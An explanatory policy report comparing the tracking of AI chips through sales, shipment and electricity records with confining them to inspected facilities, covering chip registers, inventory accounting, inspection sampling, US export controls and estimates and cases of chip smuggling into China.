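# Tracking AI chips through sales, shipments and electricity use, compared with centralised computing facilities

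## What does it mean to track computing power instead of confining it?

Companies train and run advanced AI systems on specialised chips, often many thousands in one building, and only a few firms can make those chips. Governments that want some control over AI have therefore taken an interest in the hardware, which can be overseen in two broad ways. Under tracking, owners keep their chips wherever they like, and an authority follows records of who bought the chips, where they were shipped and how much electricity each site uses. Under consolidation, owners may install AI chips only in a limited number of declared facilities, which are data centres they have reported to the authority and opened to its inspectors.

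Suppose a company buys 5,000 H100s, the data-centre chip from the American firm Nvidia that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the price of sixteen H100s at about $500,000, so the order costs a little over $150 million. An authority can learn the buyer's name, the chip model, the number of chips and the date of sale from the seller's records. The shipping papers add an address, which was correct on the day of delivery. If the company later moves the servers to another site, neither record will show the move.

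The company's electricity use is harder to hide. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses a figure of 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s. The company's 625 servers would therefore draw about 6.4 megawatts before cooling, storage and networking, as much as several thousand American households. The authority can learn from the electricity bill that something large is running at the address, but not whether it is AI or, if it is, whether the company is training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one.

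Now suppose the law lets the company install the chips only in an inspected building. Inspectors can count them, compare serial numbers with the sales record, look at how the servers are connected, and return a month later to count again. If any are missing, the company has broken the rule by moving them, whatever it meant to do with them. Physical access may also let inspectors check what work the chips are doing, but that is much harder than counting them.

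### The units

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI systems. Training creates or changes a model by processing a large body of data and adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference means running a finished model, for instance to answer a question. One training run takes far more compute than one answer, but Sastry and colleagues judge that most AI compute goes to inference because popular models give so many answers.

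An AI chip is a processor built for AI work in data centres. The term excludes ordinary gaming cards, but some of those can also run AI models, so the boundary is not sharp. Scher and colleagues gave up on separating AI chips from other advanced chips and based the limits in their draft treaty on total computing capacity. A cluster is a set of chips connected so they can work on one task.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion FLOP per second in the common 16-bit number format. Chips run below this peak in real training, but at half that speed, the company's 5,000 chips would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under five days. They would take less than three weeks to perform 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly the training compute of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

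Chips differ in speed, so researchers convert them into H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Sales*, a public database of estimates of the world's AI hardware from the research organisation Epoch AI, divides each chip's peak speed in 8-bit operations by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 scores about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues use 16-bit speed instead. The choice rarely matters much, because a chip's peak speed usually doubles when the numbers it handles are half as long. Both methods use published specifications, and chips with equal scores can perform differently on real work.

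### Why governments look to chips at all

According to data used by Sastry and colleagues, the compute behind notable AI models doubled about every six months after 2010 and grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. Developers paid for it because more compute reliably gave them more capable models. This makes compute worth tracking, and Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties determine whether it can be tracked.

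Compute is detectable because large-scale training needs thousands of chips, tens of megawatts of power and a building that may cover several football fields. It is excludable because using a chip requires either holding it or renting time on it, and the holder can cut off a renter's access. Nobody can cut off access to a published algorithm in this way; the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. Compute is also quantifiable, since an inspector can count chips and look up their speed and memory, whereas there is no good unit for a research team's talent. The supply chain is concentrated because only one or two companies can do the work at several steps.

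These properties apply to compute in large quantities. A single copy of a finished model runs on comparatively few chips, and Sastry and colleagues concede that it is extremely difficult to find out which computers are running it. They also concede that detection would get harder if developers learned to spread one training run over many data centres. Some facilities could be underground or inside other industrial plants, although they knew of no AI supercomputer hidden this way. Their case for governing AI through chips applies to industrial quantities of compute, and they recommend leaving small-scale computing alone.

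### From chip designer to data centre

The supply chain starts with the companies that design the chips. NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres. AMD sells competing chips, Google and Amazon design their own, and Huawei supplies the Chinese market. Epoch AI estimates that these five firms' products make up the vast majority of the world's dedicated AI computing power.

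Most chip designers own no factory and send their designs to a foundry, mainly TSMC in Taiwan. In 2020, TSMC held roughly 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips, and Samsung held the rest. TSMC depends on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light to draw the circuits. Only ASML in the Netherlands makes them. Fewer than two dozen plants in the world could produce advanced AI chips, according to a 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk by an employee of the AI company Anthropic writing in a personal capacity. Manufacturers already mark each chip with a unique number, so an official register could begin tracking chips as they leave the factory.

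Finished chips then go to firms that mount them in servers, and sometimes through distributors, before they reach a data centre. Sales records become less clear at this point because vendors such as Nvidia book a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. If the company with the 5,000 H100s bought complete servers, Nvidia's books may not list it. Chips that a firm designs for its own use are also hard to track through sales. Google holds around a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*, and about three quarters of that is in its own TPUs. There is no ordinary sale of these chips to an outside buyer, so Epoch AI has to work from what Google's supplier Broadcom reports.

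Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Ownership may have begun to spread somewhat since then. In the quarter to October 2026, the largest cloud and internet companies bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products, while smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises bought $47.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Sales to the smaller buyers had nearly tripled in a year, while sales to the largest companies had grown by 71%.

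An authority could monitor the big five companies with a small staff, but the remaining chips would be harder to track. Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, so the 29% outside the big five comes to nearly 6 million, or more than a thousand purchases the size of the one in the example. About 4 million of the 20 million were not yet running, assuming a chip takes three months to go from sale to operation. All these totals are rough estimates that Epoch AI pieces together from company accounts, analysts and press reports, and most of its ranges for chip sales span a factor of about two. No public count comes close to a list of individual chips, though a government that could demand invoices would surely do better.

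### Four questions that are easy to run together

The *Asterisk* essay separated who owns the chips, what they are for, and whether they sit in a country that enforces the rules. With electricity added, there are four things an authority might want to know:

- who owns the chips
- where they are
- how much power they draw
- what they are computing

Knowing who owns AI chips is a poor guide to who uses them or where they are. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Anthropic about 1.2 million. Both companies rented nearly all of them. An authority with a perfect list of owners would have seen Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google, but almost no sign of OpenAI or Anthropic, two of the most important AI developers. The list wouldn't have shown where the chips were either, since American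 cloud companies commonly build data centres abroad.

Estimating a facility's computing power from its electricity use requires knowing which chips it contains. OpenAI disclosed that its compute drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, a rise of nine or ten times. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity behind those figures rose about seventeenfold, so judging OpenAI's growth by electricity alone would have missed a good part of it.

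What the chips compute is the hardest of the four to establish from outside. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly equally between inference and the combined work of research and training. In 2024, research and training took the larger share. Google and Meta also use AI chips to choose advertisements and recommend content. Accurate records of the chips' owner, address and electricity use would be compatible with any of these uses. Checking the computation itself is called chip-use verification.

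### Which country, or which building

Controlling where chips are can mean setting rules about countries or rules about buildings. American export controls are rules about countries. In October 2022 the US government banned the sale of the chips most relevant to AI to Chinese organisations. The restrictions, which were updated a year later, did not cover consumer gaming chips. Nvidia's forecast of November 2026 still assumed no revenue from data-centre computing products in China, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). Chips can also reach China through diversion, which is the movement of a chip to a buyer, place or use other than the one declared or licensed. Epoch AI's estimates for China exclude smuggled chips.

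Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. Their draft agreement would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility, and would at first give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips inside these facilities.

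If the company in the example is in Ohio, then under a country rule it can keep its 5,000 chips in any warehouse in the state and move them to Texas next year. It violates the building rule as soon as it sets them up outside a monitored facility. Comparing tracking with centralised facilities means comparing it with the building rule. Country rules are not an alternative to tracking, because officials can't enforce them without knowing where the chips went.

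Confining chips to declared facilities also requires some tracking, because inspectors there cannot count chips that never arrived. Scher and colleagues therefore have their coalition of states first locate existing chips through supply-chain records, mandatory reports, power monitoring, whistleblowers and intelligence services. So the disagreement is about what an authority gains by gathering the chips together once it has found them, and whether that is worth the disruption.

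### What the oversight is for

Whether tracking is good enough depends on the aim, and there are at least three.

Export control is meant to keep chips away from particular countries or buyers. To enforce it, an authority has to know the buyer and the country, but mostly doesn't need to know what the chips compute. However, a customer in a restricted country can rent time on chips located legally elsewhere, so the policy can fail even when every location record is accurate. Sastry and colleagues describe proposals to close this large gap by making cloud companies verify their customers' identities, much as banks do.

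A government regulating AI domestically wants to know which companies on its territory are building the largest models, so that it can apply safety rules to them. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. The 5,000 H100s have about a twentieth of that speed, and at half their peak speed they would take about fifteen months to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the company might well have had nothing to report. A domestic regulator can also call on courts, subpoenas and a small number of cloud providers, and can expect most firms to report honestly.

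An international limit on training is far more demanding. Scher and colleagues would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². The same 5,000 chips would pass 10²² FLOP in a little over an hour. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips, so neither would trust the other's sales records. The proposed agreement would also let companies keep running existing models, so a large, lawfully owned, fully powered cluster at a known address could be permitted or forbidden depending on the computation. Tracking that satisfies an export-control office could therefore leave the parties to such an agreement without the fact they most need, which is what the chips are computing.

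## How would a register of AI chips work, from factory to scrap?

A chip register is an official record of each AI chip's identity, owner, location and transfers. It would work much like a vehicle register: the manufacturer opens an entry for the chip, each sale updates it, and a scrapping certificate closes it. Most reports would come from the companies that hold the chips, and some would have a reason to lie, so the authority running the register would want to check each report against a record kept by someone else.

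### From the factory to the scrapyard

Each of the 5,000 H100s that the company in Ohio bought starts on a silicon wafer, where TSMC makes it alongside dozens of others. Packaging plants then cut up the wafer and mount the chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that an international consortium of governments monitor the factories, for instance with continuous video of the key machines, to count the chips they produce. Wafers and loose chips would then travel under a chain of custody, in which whoever last held a missing item is held responsible for it. Custody matters at this stage because packaging is less concentrated than fabrication.

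The manufacturer enters each finished chip's unique number in the register. Scher and colleagues would also monitor the production of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need and which comes mostly from two or three companies. Each H100 uses a fixed number of memory stacks, so the memory suppliers' delivery records can provide a rough check on the number of chips the manufacturer reports.

When Nvidia sells the chip, it reports the serial number and the buyer. *How to Enforce The Chip Ban* (Schneider, Fist and Heim, 2023) proposes that this report go to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that enforces export controls. The buyer's invoice can confirm the report. If the buyer is a server maker such as Dell or Supermicro, it becomes the registered owner and has to report which chips it put in which server and who bought the server. The authority can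 then match the server maker's serial numbers with Nvidia's. An inspector can later read the number electronically or on the chip itself.

Shipping is harder to cross-check. The exporter's report of what it is sending and where should agree with the customs entry in the receiving country, but customs forms describe goods by category and value, not by serial number. Schneider and colleagues reported that BIS could not use American trade data to see where controlled goods were going, because the product categories did not match. In June 2025, researchers were still asking BIS to make companies notify it when they export advanced AI chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* (2025). Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, countries would have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, even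 within their own borders, and wait for approval. Inspectors could watch the move.

If the company in Ohio resells the chip, it reports the new owner, and the new owner reports the purchase. If only one of them reports, the authority can investigate the mismatch. The seller has good reason to report the sale if the law holds the last registered owner responsible for the chip.

Repairs are easy to overlook. When a chip fails under warranty, the vendor may take it back and send a replacement with a different serial number, even though the chip's owner has bought and sold nothing. The owner and the repair firm should both record the two serial numbers. Scher and colleagues would treat broken chips as working ones until somebody certifies their destruction, because a repair shop could fix and resell them. They also suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price.

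When a chip is scrapped, its owner files a destruction certificate. The draft treaty requires an inspector to oversee the destruction and bans the sale of salvaged parts without permission. Without a rule like this, the easiest way to hide a chip would be to report it as scrapped. Shavit's version is looser and relies on an investigation if an owner reports a large number of chips lost or damaged beyond recognition.

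### Who would keep it, and what for

Shavit proposes a directory of chip owners to help verify rules about AI training. Inspectors would use it to pick chips at random and examine them. Governments that distrust each other would have to trust the same directory, so Shavit would have an international consortium maintain it. Private individuals could be exempt as long as they hold only a small fraction of the chips.

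*Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* (Cheng, 2024), written for the research group Convergence Analysis, considers an American register run by BIS, in which manufacturers register their chips and owners report transfers. Convergence Analysis expected the manufacturers' part to need little administration, because Nvidia and AMD had over 95% of the market for high-end AI chips and BIS would have to deal with only two or three vendors. American law already requires similar reports for arms and some military technology. Convergence Analysis did not expect the government to require security features on the chips themselves, which it considered difficult to implement and probably possible to bypass.

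Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would start by registering the chips already in use. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would submit a register of every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, listing its location, the type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and how the chips are connected. Each country would update its register at least every 90 days.

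To check these declarations, national authorities would collect several years of sales records from chip designers, start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq, and server makers, and look for purchases that don't match any declared cluster. Scher and colleagues argue that even a classified government programme will probably have bought its chips through a traceable channel at some point. This is plausible if the programme uses chips from Nvidia, but much less so if the government can order chips from its own factories.

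Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue for following the chips rather than looking for data centres, partly because covert data centres may be difficult to detect and partly because distributed training lets many small facilities train one model together. They propose counting the chips once, either in the data centres or as they leave the factory, and then keeping them under observation so that inspectors don't have to find every chip again each year.

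### Balancing the books

Nuclear inspectors have long done this kind of accounting with uranium and plutonium. Applied to chips, their rule is:

opening stock + receipts − transfers out − destroyed chips = the stock inspectors should find

The gap between this figure and what inspectors find is called "material unaccounted for". The US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted For*, a glossary entry based on international safeguards documents, distinguishes bulk material from countable items. A small gap is normal at a plant that processes uranium in bulk, because no measurement is exact. For countable items the gap should be zero, and anything else calls for an investigation. Chips are countable, so a register could hold their owners to the stricter standard.

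The filings could also follow the nuclear model. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* describes an initial report, reports of changes in the inventory, and a material balance report. American nuclear plants already balance their accounts in much the same way under rules from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which defines the inventory difference as the recorded stock minus the physical stock.

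Suppose the company in Ohio starts the year with its 5,000 H100s. It receives 1,200 more, sells 400, and has certificates for 50 that it destroyed. The books therefore show 5,750 chips. Inspectors count 5,690, so 60 are missing.

Comparing serial numbers shows that 72 of the 5,750 registered chips are not in the building, while 12 chips in the building are still registered to the server vendor. The vendor's repair records show that these 12 replaced 12 broken chips under warranty, but nobody reported the swap. That leaves 60 missing chips. The customer who bought the 400 has a delivery note for 420, which accounts for another 20.

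Nobody can explain the remaining 40 chips. At about $31,000 each, they are worth $1.25 million, and they would make a cluster more than twice the size the draft treaty allows outside monitored facilities.

The company could have hidden a secret sale of the 40 chips by filing false certificates of their destruction, and its books would have balanced. It could also have recorded a false sale to a cooperative buyer, which would have moved the gap into the buyer's books until somebody counted the buyer's stock. The formula is therefore only as reliable as the second records, and inspectors have to apply it to all the owners. Their combined stocks should equal the number of chips the factories have produced minus the number inspectors have seen destroyed.

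### How many chips to check

Inspectors can count every chip in one building but not worldwide. Schneider and colleagues point out that BIS has checked larger items such as lithography machines after export but could never check millions of chips this way. They propose checking a random sample to see whether the registered owners still have their chips.

If a share f of the registered chips is missing, the chance that n random checks find at least one missing chip is about 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With 1% missing, 300 checks give a 95% chance. With 0.1% missing, 300 checks give a 26% chance, and inspectors need about 3,000 to reach 95%. The size of the total stock hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

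Schneider and colleagues estimate that 5,000 checks a year would give BIS more than 90% confidence that nobody was smuggling chips on the scale of a supercomputer (thousands of chips). By the formula, 5,000 checks give 90% confidence of detecting smuggling when about one chip in 2,200 is missing. That is about 900 chips in a register of two million, but if the register grows to 20 million, it is over 9,000, enough for a large cluster. BIS would have to increase checks in step with sales to keep the same protection.

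Clerical mistakes also weaken the test. In the Ohio example, 32 of the 72 absent chips had an innocent explanation. A sample of 300 would have included at least one of these about four times in five, and BIS would have had to investigate any it found before treating a missing chip as evidence of diversion. Sampling works well only if owners keep the register very accurate.

Shavit uses similar arithmetic to look for chips used in a forbidden training run. Here f is the share of an owner's chips used in the run, multiplied by the chance that a chip kept evidence of it. The evidence would be an occasional snapshot of the chip's memory, which chips would need special firmware to record. A run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy about 4,000 H100s for a year at full speed. If the owner has 100,000 chips, about 60 checks a year give a 90% chance of finding at least one that was used. A run the size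 of GPT-3's, at 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, would occupy only ten H100s for the year, and inspectors would need about 24,300 checks for the same chance.

Shavit calculates that policing training runs of around 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 232,000 checks a year worldwide, assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Shavit thinks a bureaucracy about the size of the IAEA could manage this. But at the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the same formula gives more than two million checks a year. Random sampling is much better suited to policing the largest training runs than to enforcing a limit this low.

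These calculations apply only to declared chips. Inspectors draw their sample from the register, so they cannot pick a chip that was never entered in it. If a factory secretly sold 1,000 unregistered chips, inspectors could check every chip on the register and find none missing. To detect the sale, they would need a clue from another source, such as the factory video, the memory deliveries, a suspicious electricity bill or a whistleblower.

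Checks on declared chips can also fail. An owner who has passed a chip on can borrow it back for the inspection if they know in advance which chip the inspectors want. Some owners have passed inspections with non-functional replica servers, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*. Inspectors should therefore come at short notice and read the serial number from a working chip. Shavit also proposes checking for signs of physical tampering, and letting a company that doesn't want inspectors in its data centre send the server to a neutral site with the storage removed.

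### Gaps and objections

Any register would start late, because nobody had to register the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. Old sales records and compulsory declarations could bring many of these chips onto the register, and the rest would matter less as they age, since AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years. This would take time. The draft treaty gives countries 120 days to find all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, but the timetable Scher and colleagues attach to it allows two years for the smallest ones. They also estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have already been smuggled into China. These would be the hardest to register because neither the seller nor the owner is likely to come forward.

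Second-hand sales pose legal as well as practical problems. BIS can make an American company report a sale, but Convergence Analysis found no precedent for making two foreign companies report a sale to each other. The US government could try to require this by expanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies American export controls to foreign goods made with American technology. Companies that refused to report would risk losing access to future chips. This threat might well work, since most companies involved want to buy from Nvidia again, but Convergence Analysis expects substantial resistance from American allies.

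A register based on sales would also miss the chips that Google makes for itself, but registering chips at the factory instead would easily fix this.

Chips from makers outside the scheme are a more serious problem. Huawei would have no reason to report to BIS. A campaign page from the Center for AI Safety, which argues for tighter export controls, puts Huawei's capacity at only 200,000 AI chips a year, but the figure may be out of date. An American register could help to enforce American export controls without listing any Huawei chips, but an international limit on training would have to cover them, because a country could otherwise do its forbidden training on unregistered chips. Scher and colleagues propose stopping production at any factory that inspectors cannot monitor, which would require China's full cooperation. Shavit thinks new factories would be hard to hide if other countries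 kept track of lithography equipment.

Companies may object that a register exposes trade secrets. A full list would show how much computing power each company has and where, which competitors and foreign intelligence services would like to know. Scher and colleagues reduce this exposure by having international inspectors check only limited samples of the sales data. Their treaty still requires countries to disclose the location of every large cluster, including military ones, but it allows less intrusive inspections at sensitive sites.

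The burden on small owners looks easier to limit. Reporting the transfer of a $31,000 chip takes little effort compared with buying it, and the proposals by Shavit and by Scher and colleagues both leave out most individuals. It is harder to decide which chips to register. In CNAS's *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024), researchers who support a chip register told BIS that separating data-centre chips from consumer ones is to some extent intractable. Some gaming cards are useful for AI, but registering them would mean dealing with millions of ordinary buyers.

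BIS may be the weakest part of an American register. Convergence Analysis concluded that the president could order BIS to create one but usually could not increase the agency's funding without Congress, and described the agency as severely underfunded. According to Schneider and colleagues, BIS had only two export-enforcement staff in China in 2023. They estimated that their proposed inspection programme would cost less than $5 million a year, or under $1,000 per check. That seems low if an official has to fly abroad to read a serial number, but more realistic if, as they suggest, inspectors can use the chip companies' existing maintenance networks. The estimate is also much smaller than the $44.6 million a year that another think tank wanted for modernising BIS as a whole.

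### What the law already requires

American law contains several parts of a register, but not a complete one. The Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which the US government issued in January 2025 after chips made by TSMC had reached Huawei, covers the factory stage. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes it as an attempt to stop China from getting advanced chips through the foundries. Checking a foundry's customers helps keep diverted chips out of the supply chain, but it doesn't show where a chip is two years later.

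Another rule, from January 2026, allows companies to sell Nvidia's H200, a more advanced version of the H100, to China under licence. According to *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, by the think tank IAPS, exporters and final recipients must submit plans for vetting customers and securing the chips, along with lists of remote users in countries of concern. The chips must also pass through a laboratory in the United States for performance testing, which would be a convenient place to record serial numbers. IAPS argues that BIS has almost no leverage once the chips are in China. The rule may also be producing few new records, since Nvidia has said it stopped selling licensed H200s.

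The Chip Security Act would go further. It would give the Commerce Department authority to verify the location and ownership of exported chips, according to BISI. The version that a House committee approved in March 2026 gives the department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for these chips, which could be an electronic location check or a periodic on-site audit or inventory. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but Congress had not yet passed it.

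The chip industry's trade association has called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays a congressman's account that Nvidia staff told him the company could implement them. The association's objection hardly applies to inventories, which need no new technology. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author claims no legal expertise, makes the better criticism that "periodic" inspections need not be random or unannounced, so owners could have time to prepare. The requirement also covers only chips that companies export or transfer abroad, so it would not apply to the 5,000 H100s in Ohio.

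## How well have sales and shipment controls kept track of chips so far?

American export controls, in force since October 2022, are the largest real test so far of tracking AI chips through sales and shipment records. Chinese companies have had strong reasons to get around them. With no register of chips, BIS has relied on licences, buyers' declarations and occasional visits to the places where the chips are supposed to be.

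### Licences, declarations and visits

A licence is the government's permission for a particular export. The Commerce Department keeps a list of controlled goods. Whether a listed item needs a licence depends on its destination, who will use it and for what, according to a Department of Justice court filing. BIS approves or refuses each application with advice from other agencies.

The buyer also declares who will use the chips and where. The seller has to watch for warning signs, such as an unknown company placing a very large order. Only an end-use check compares the paperwork with the chips themselves. In this check, which can take place after delivery, an official visits the declared address to see whether the chips are there and who is using them.

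BIS can make few such visits. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, found that one American officer handled investigations, inspections and outreach for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. BIS had $55 million for all export enforcement in 2024. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from just three cases that journalists had described.

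Many buyers did not need a licence. BIS required one for sales to China and to companies with a Chinese parent, but until November 2026 an independent company in Malaysia or Singapore could buy H100s without applying. The Biden administration issued a rule in January 2025 that would have required licences worldwide, but the government never enforced it. Apart from customs forms, the only records of sales that needed no licence were the companies' own.

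### How chips drop out of the records

Smugglers typically buy chips through a company in East or Southeast Asia and then re-export them to China, according to Grunewald and Fist. The American seller's records end with an apparently lawful sale, for example to a Malaysian customer. The next sale is between two foreign companies, and BIS cannot easily make them report it.

The Malaysian customer may also be a shell company set up only to make the purchase. People can register one within days, but investigators may need years to establish what it did. By then the owners may have closed it, leaving nobody to question or fine. A chip register would hold the last registered owner responsible for a missing chip, but this has little force when that owner is a shell company.

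A single inspection may not catch smuggling. Grunewald and Fist recount an investigation by the technology news site The Information into an order of about 2,400 H100s for $120 million. A Chinese company placed the order through a Malaysian shell company, and the chips spent some weeks in a Malaysian data centre before they went to China. An inspector who came during those weeks would have found every chip at the declared address.

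Sellers have little legal reason to look further. An exporter commits a crime only by breaking the rules wilfully, and BIS has reportedly been reluctant to impose the civil fines that don't require proof of knowledge. A company that asks fewer questions therefore faces less legal risk. Nvidia has said that illicit trade "would be a burden on our business, not a benefit", and heavy smuggling could lead the government to close whole markets to it, but that loss is less certain than the revenue from a sale.

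### How many chips have reached China

The best-known estimate is that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. It comes from Grunewald and Fist, who modelled two smuggling routes for the think tank CNAS. In one, shell companies buy fairly small lots, which vendors then sell in China. In the other, a real cloud company in Southeast Asia orders between 10,000 and 100,000 chips a year and passes on 40% to 99% of them. Grunewald and Fist gave a 75% chance that only the shell-company route was in serious use in 2024, a 20% chance that both were, and a 5% chance that their whole framework was wrong.

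They then ran the model many times with different values for each uncertain input, which gave a 90% confidence interval of about 20,000 to 800,000 chips. The range is wide because the model multiplies uncertain inputs. For 2024, it assumes roughly 38 to 150 vendors, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying the low values gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the high values gives 1.8 million.

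Their evidence came mostly from journalists' interviews with sellers. They also found 132 listings for banned chips on Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but they called this data patchy and probably unreliable. In October 2023, they had given even odds that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later median estimate was eleven times as high, largely because reporters had since found much bigger deals.

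Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI made two estimates and averaged them. One resembles the vendor model above. The other starts from known allegations, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and corrects them in two ways:

total smuggled = alleged chips × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that came to light

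Epoch AI assumed that between 10% and 80% of all chip smuggling has come to light, with a median of 25% that it based partly on how often authorities detect tax evasion and corporate fraud. Nobody has measured this share for chips, and Epoch AI says the evidence is not enough to determine it. The estimated total varies widely across that range. If 70% of the alleged chips reached China, that is 210,000 chips. The total would then be about 260,000 if 80% of smuggling has come to light, or 2.1 million if only 10% has.

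The table shows medians compiled by Epoch AI, with 90% ranges in brackets. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended the CNAS figure to 2025. The last row is the range from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
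| Zakaria | to end of 2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | to end of 2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |
| Scher and colleagues | to 2025 | no separate figure | 100,000–1 million H100s |

Most of the gap between 140,000 and 660,000 comes from counting different things. Grunewald and Fist counted chips of all kinds in one year, while Epoch AI's headline figure covers two years and measures computing capacity. By 2025, about half the smuggled chips were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, each of which has more computing capacity than an H100. For the number of chips smuggled in 2024, their median estimates differ by only about a quarter.

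The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI modelled its vendor estimate on the CNAS one, Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, and all three rely on much of the same journalism. Epoch AI notes that averaging its two estimates narrows the range, but the resulting range is probably too narrow, because an error in the shared press reports would push both estimates in the same direction.

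The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, described below, account for 252,000 of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of allegations. No court has ruled on either case. Both involve large buyers that claimed to need the chips themselves, which is closer to the route Grunewald and Fist thought less likely.

How well the controls have worked depends on what the smuggled chips are compared with. Epoch AI's median estimate of the compute smuggled into China is about 3% of the world's AI compute, so most chips did not end up there illegally. But it is about a third of China's compute, and the controls were meant to keep advanced chips out of China. Even the low end of Epoch AI's range would be a problem for an international limit on training, because 290,000 H100-equivalents could fill 58 clusters the size of the Ohio company's.

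Prices suggest that having to buy smuggled chips hinders Chinese buyers more than it stops them. The $120 million order came to $50,000 per H100, about 60% more than the $31,000 used earlier for a legal one. Epoch AI puts resale prices at up to twice the manufacturer's price, while Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips did not cost much more than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks.

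### Four investigations

The best-established of the large cases involves Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, who pleaded guilty in October 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Hsu and others used false shipping papers to export or try to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. The chips came from a supplier in North Carolina and travelled through Singapore and Malaysia, according to the local news site Covering Katy.

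China received less than the full $160 million worth of chips. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth arrived, and officers seized more than $50 million worth in the wider operation. CyberScoop reports that the scheme involved more than 7,000 chips. Epoch AI counts 1,776 of them as having reached China, which is less than 0.3% of its estimate for all smuggling.

An indictment from November 2025 concerns a smaller scheme involving 400 A100s, which Epoch AI lists as the Janford Realtor case. The A100 is the generation before the H100, and 400 of them are equivalent to about 126 H100s. Fortune (2026) reports that law enforcement stopped two other alleged attempts, one to smuggle ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and the other to smuggle 50 H200s.

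In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people over a far larger scheme. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* identifies them as Yih-Shyan Liaw, who co-founded an American server maker; a manager in its Taiwan office; and an outside broker. Supermicro has acknowledged that the case concerns people associated with it. The company is not a defendant and says the accused deceived it. Liaw has pleaded not guilty.

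Prosecutors allege that the three had a company in Southeast Asia order about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. Many of the servers went from the United States to Taiwan, then to Southeast Asia, and finally to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

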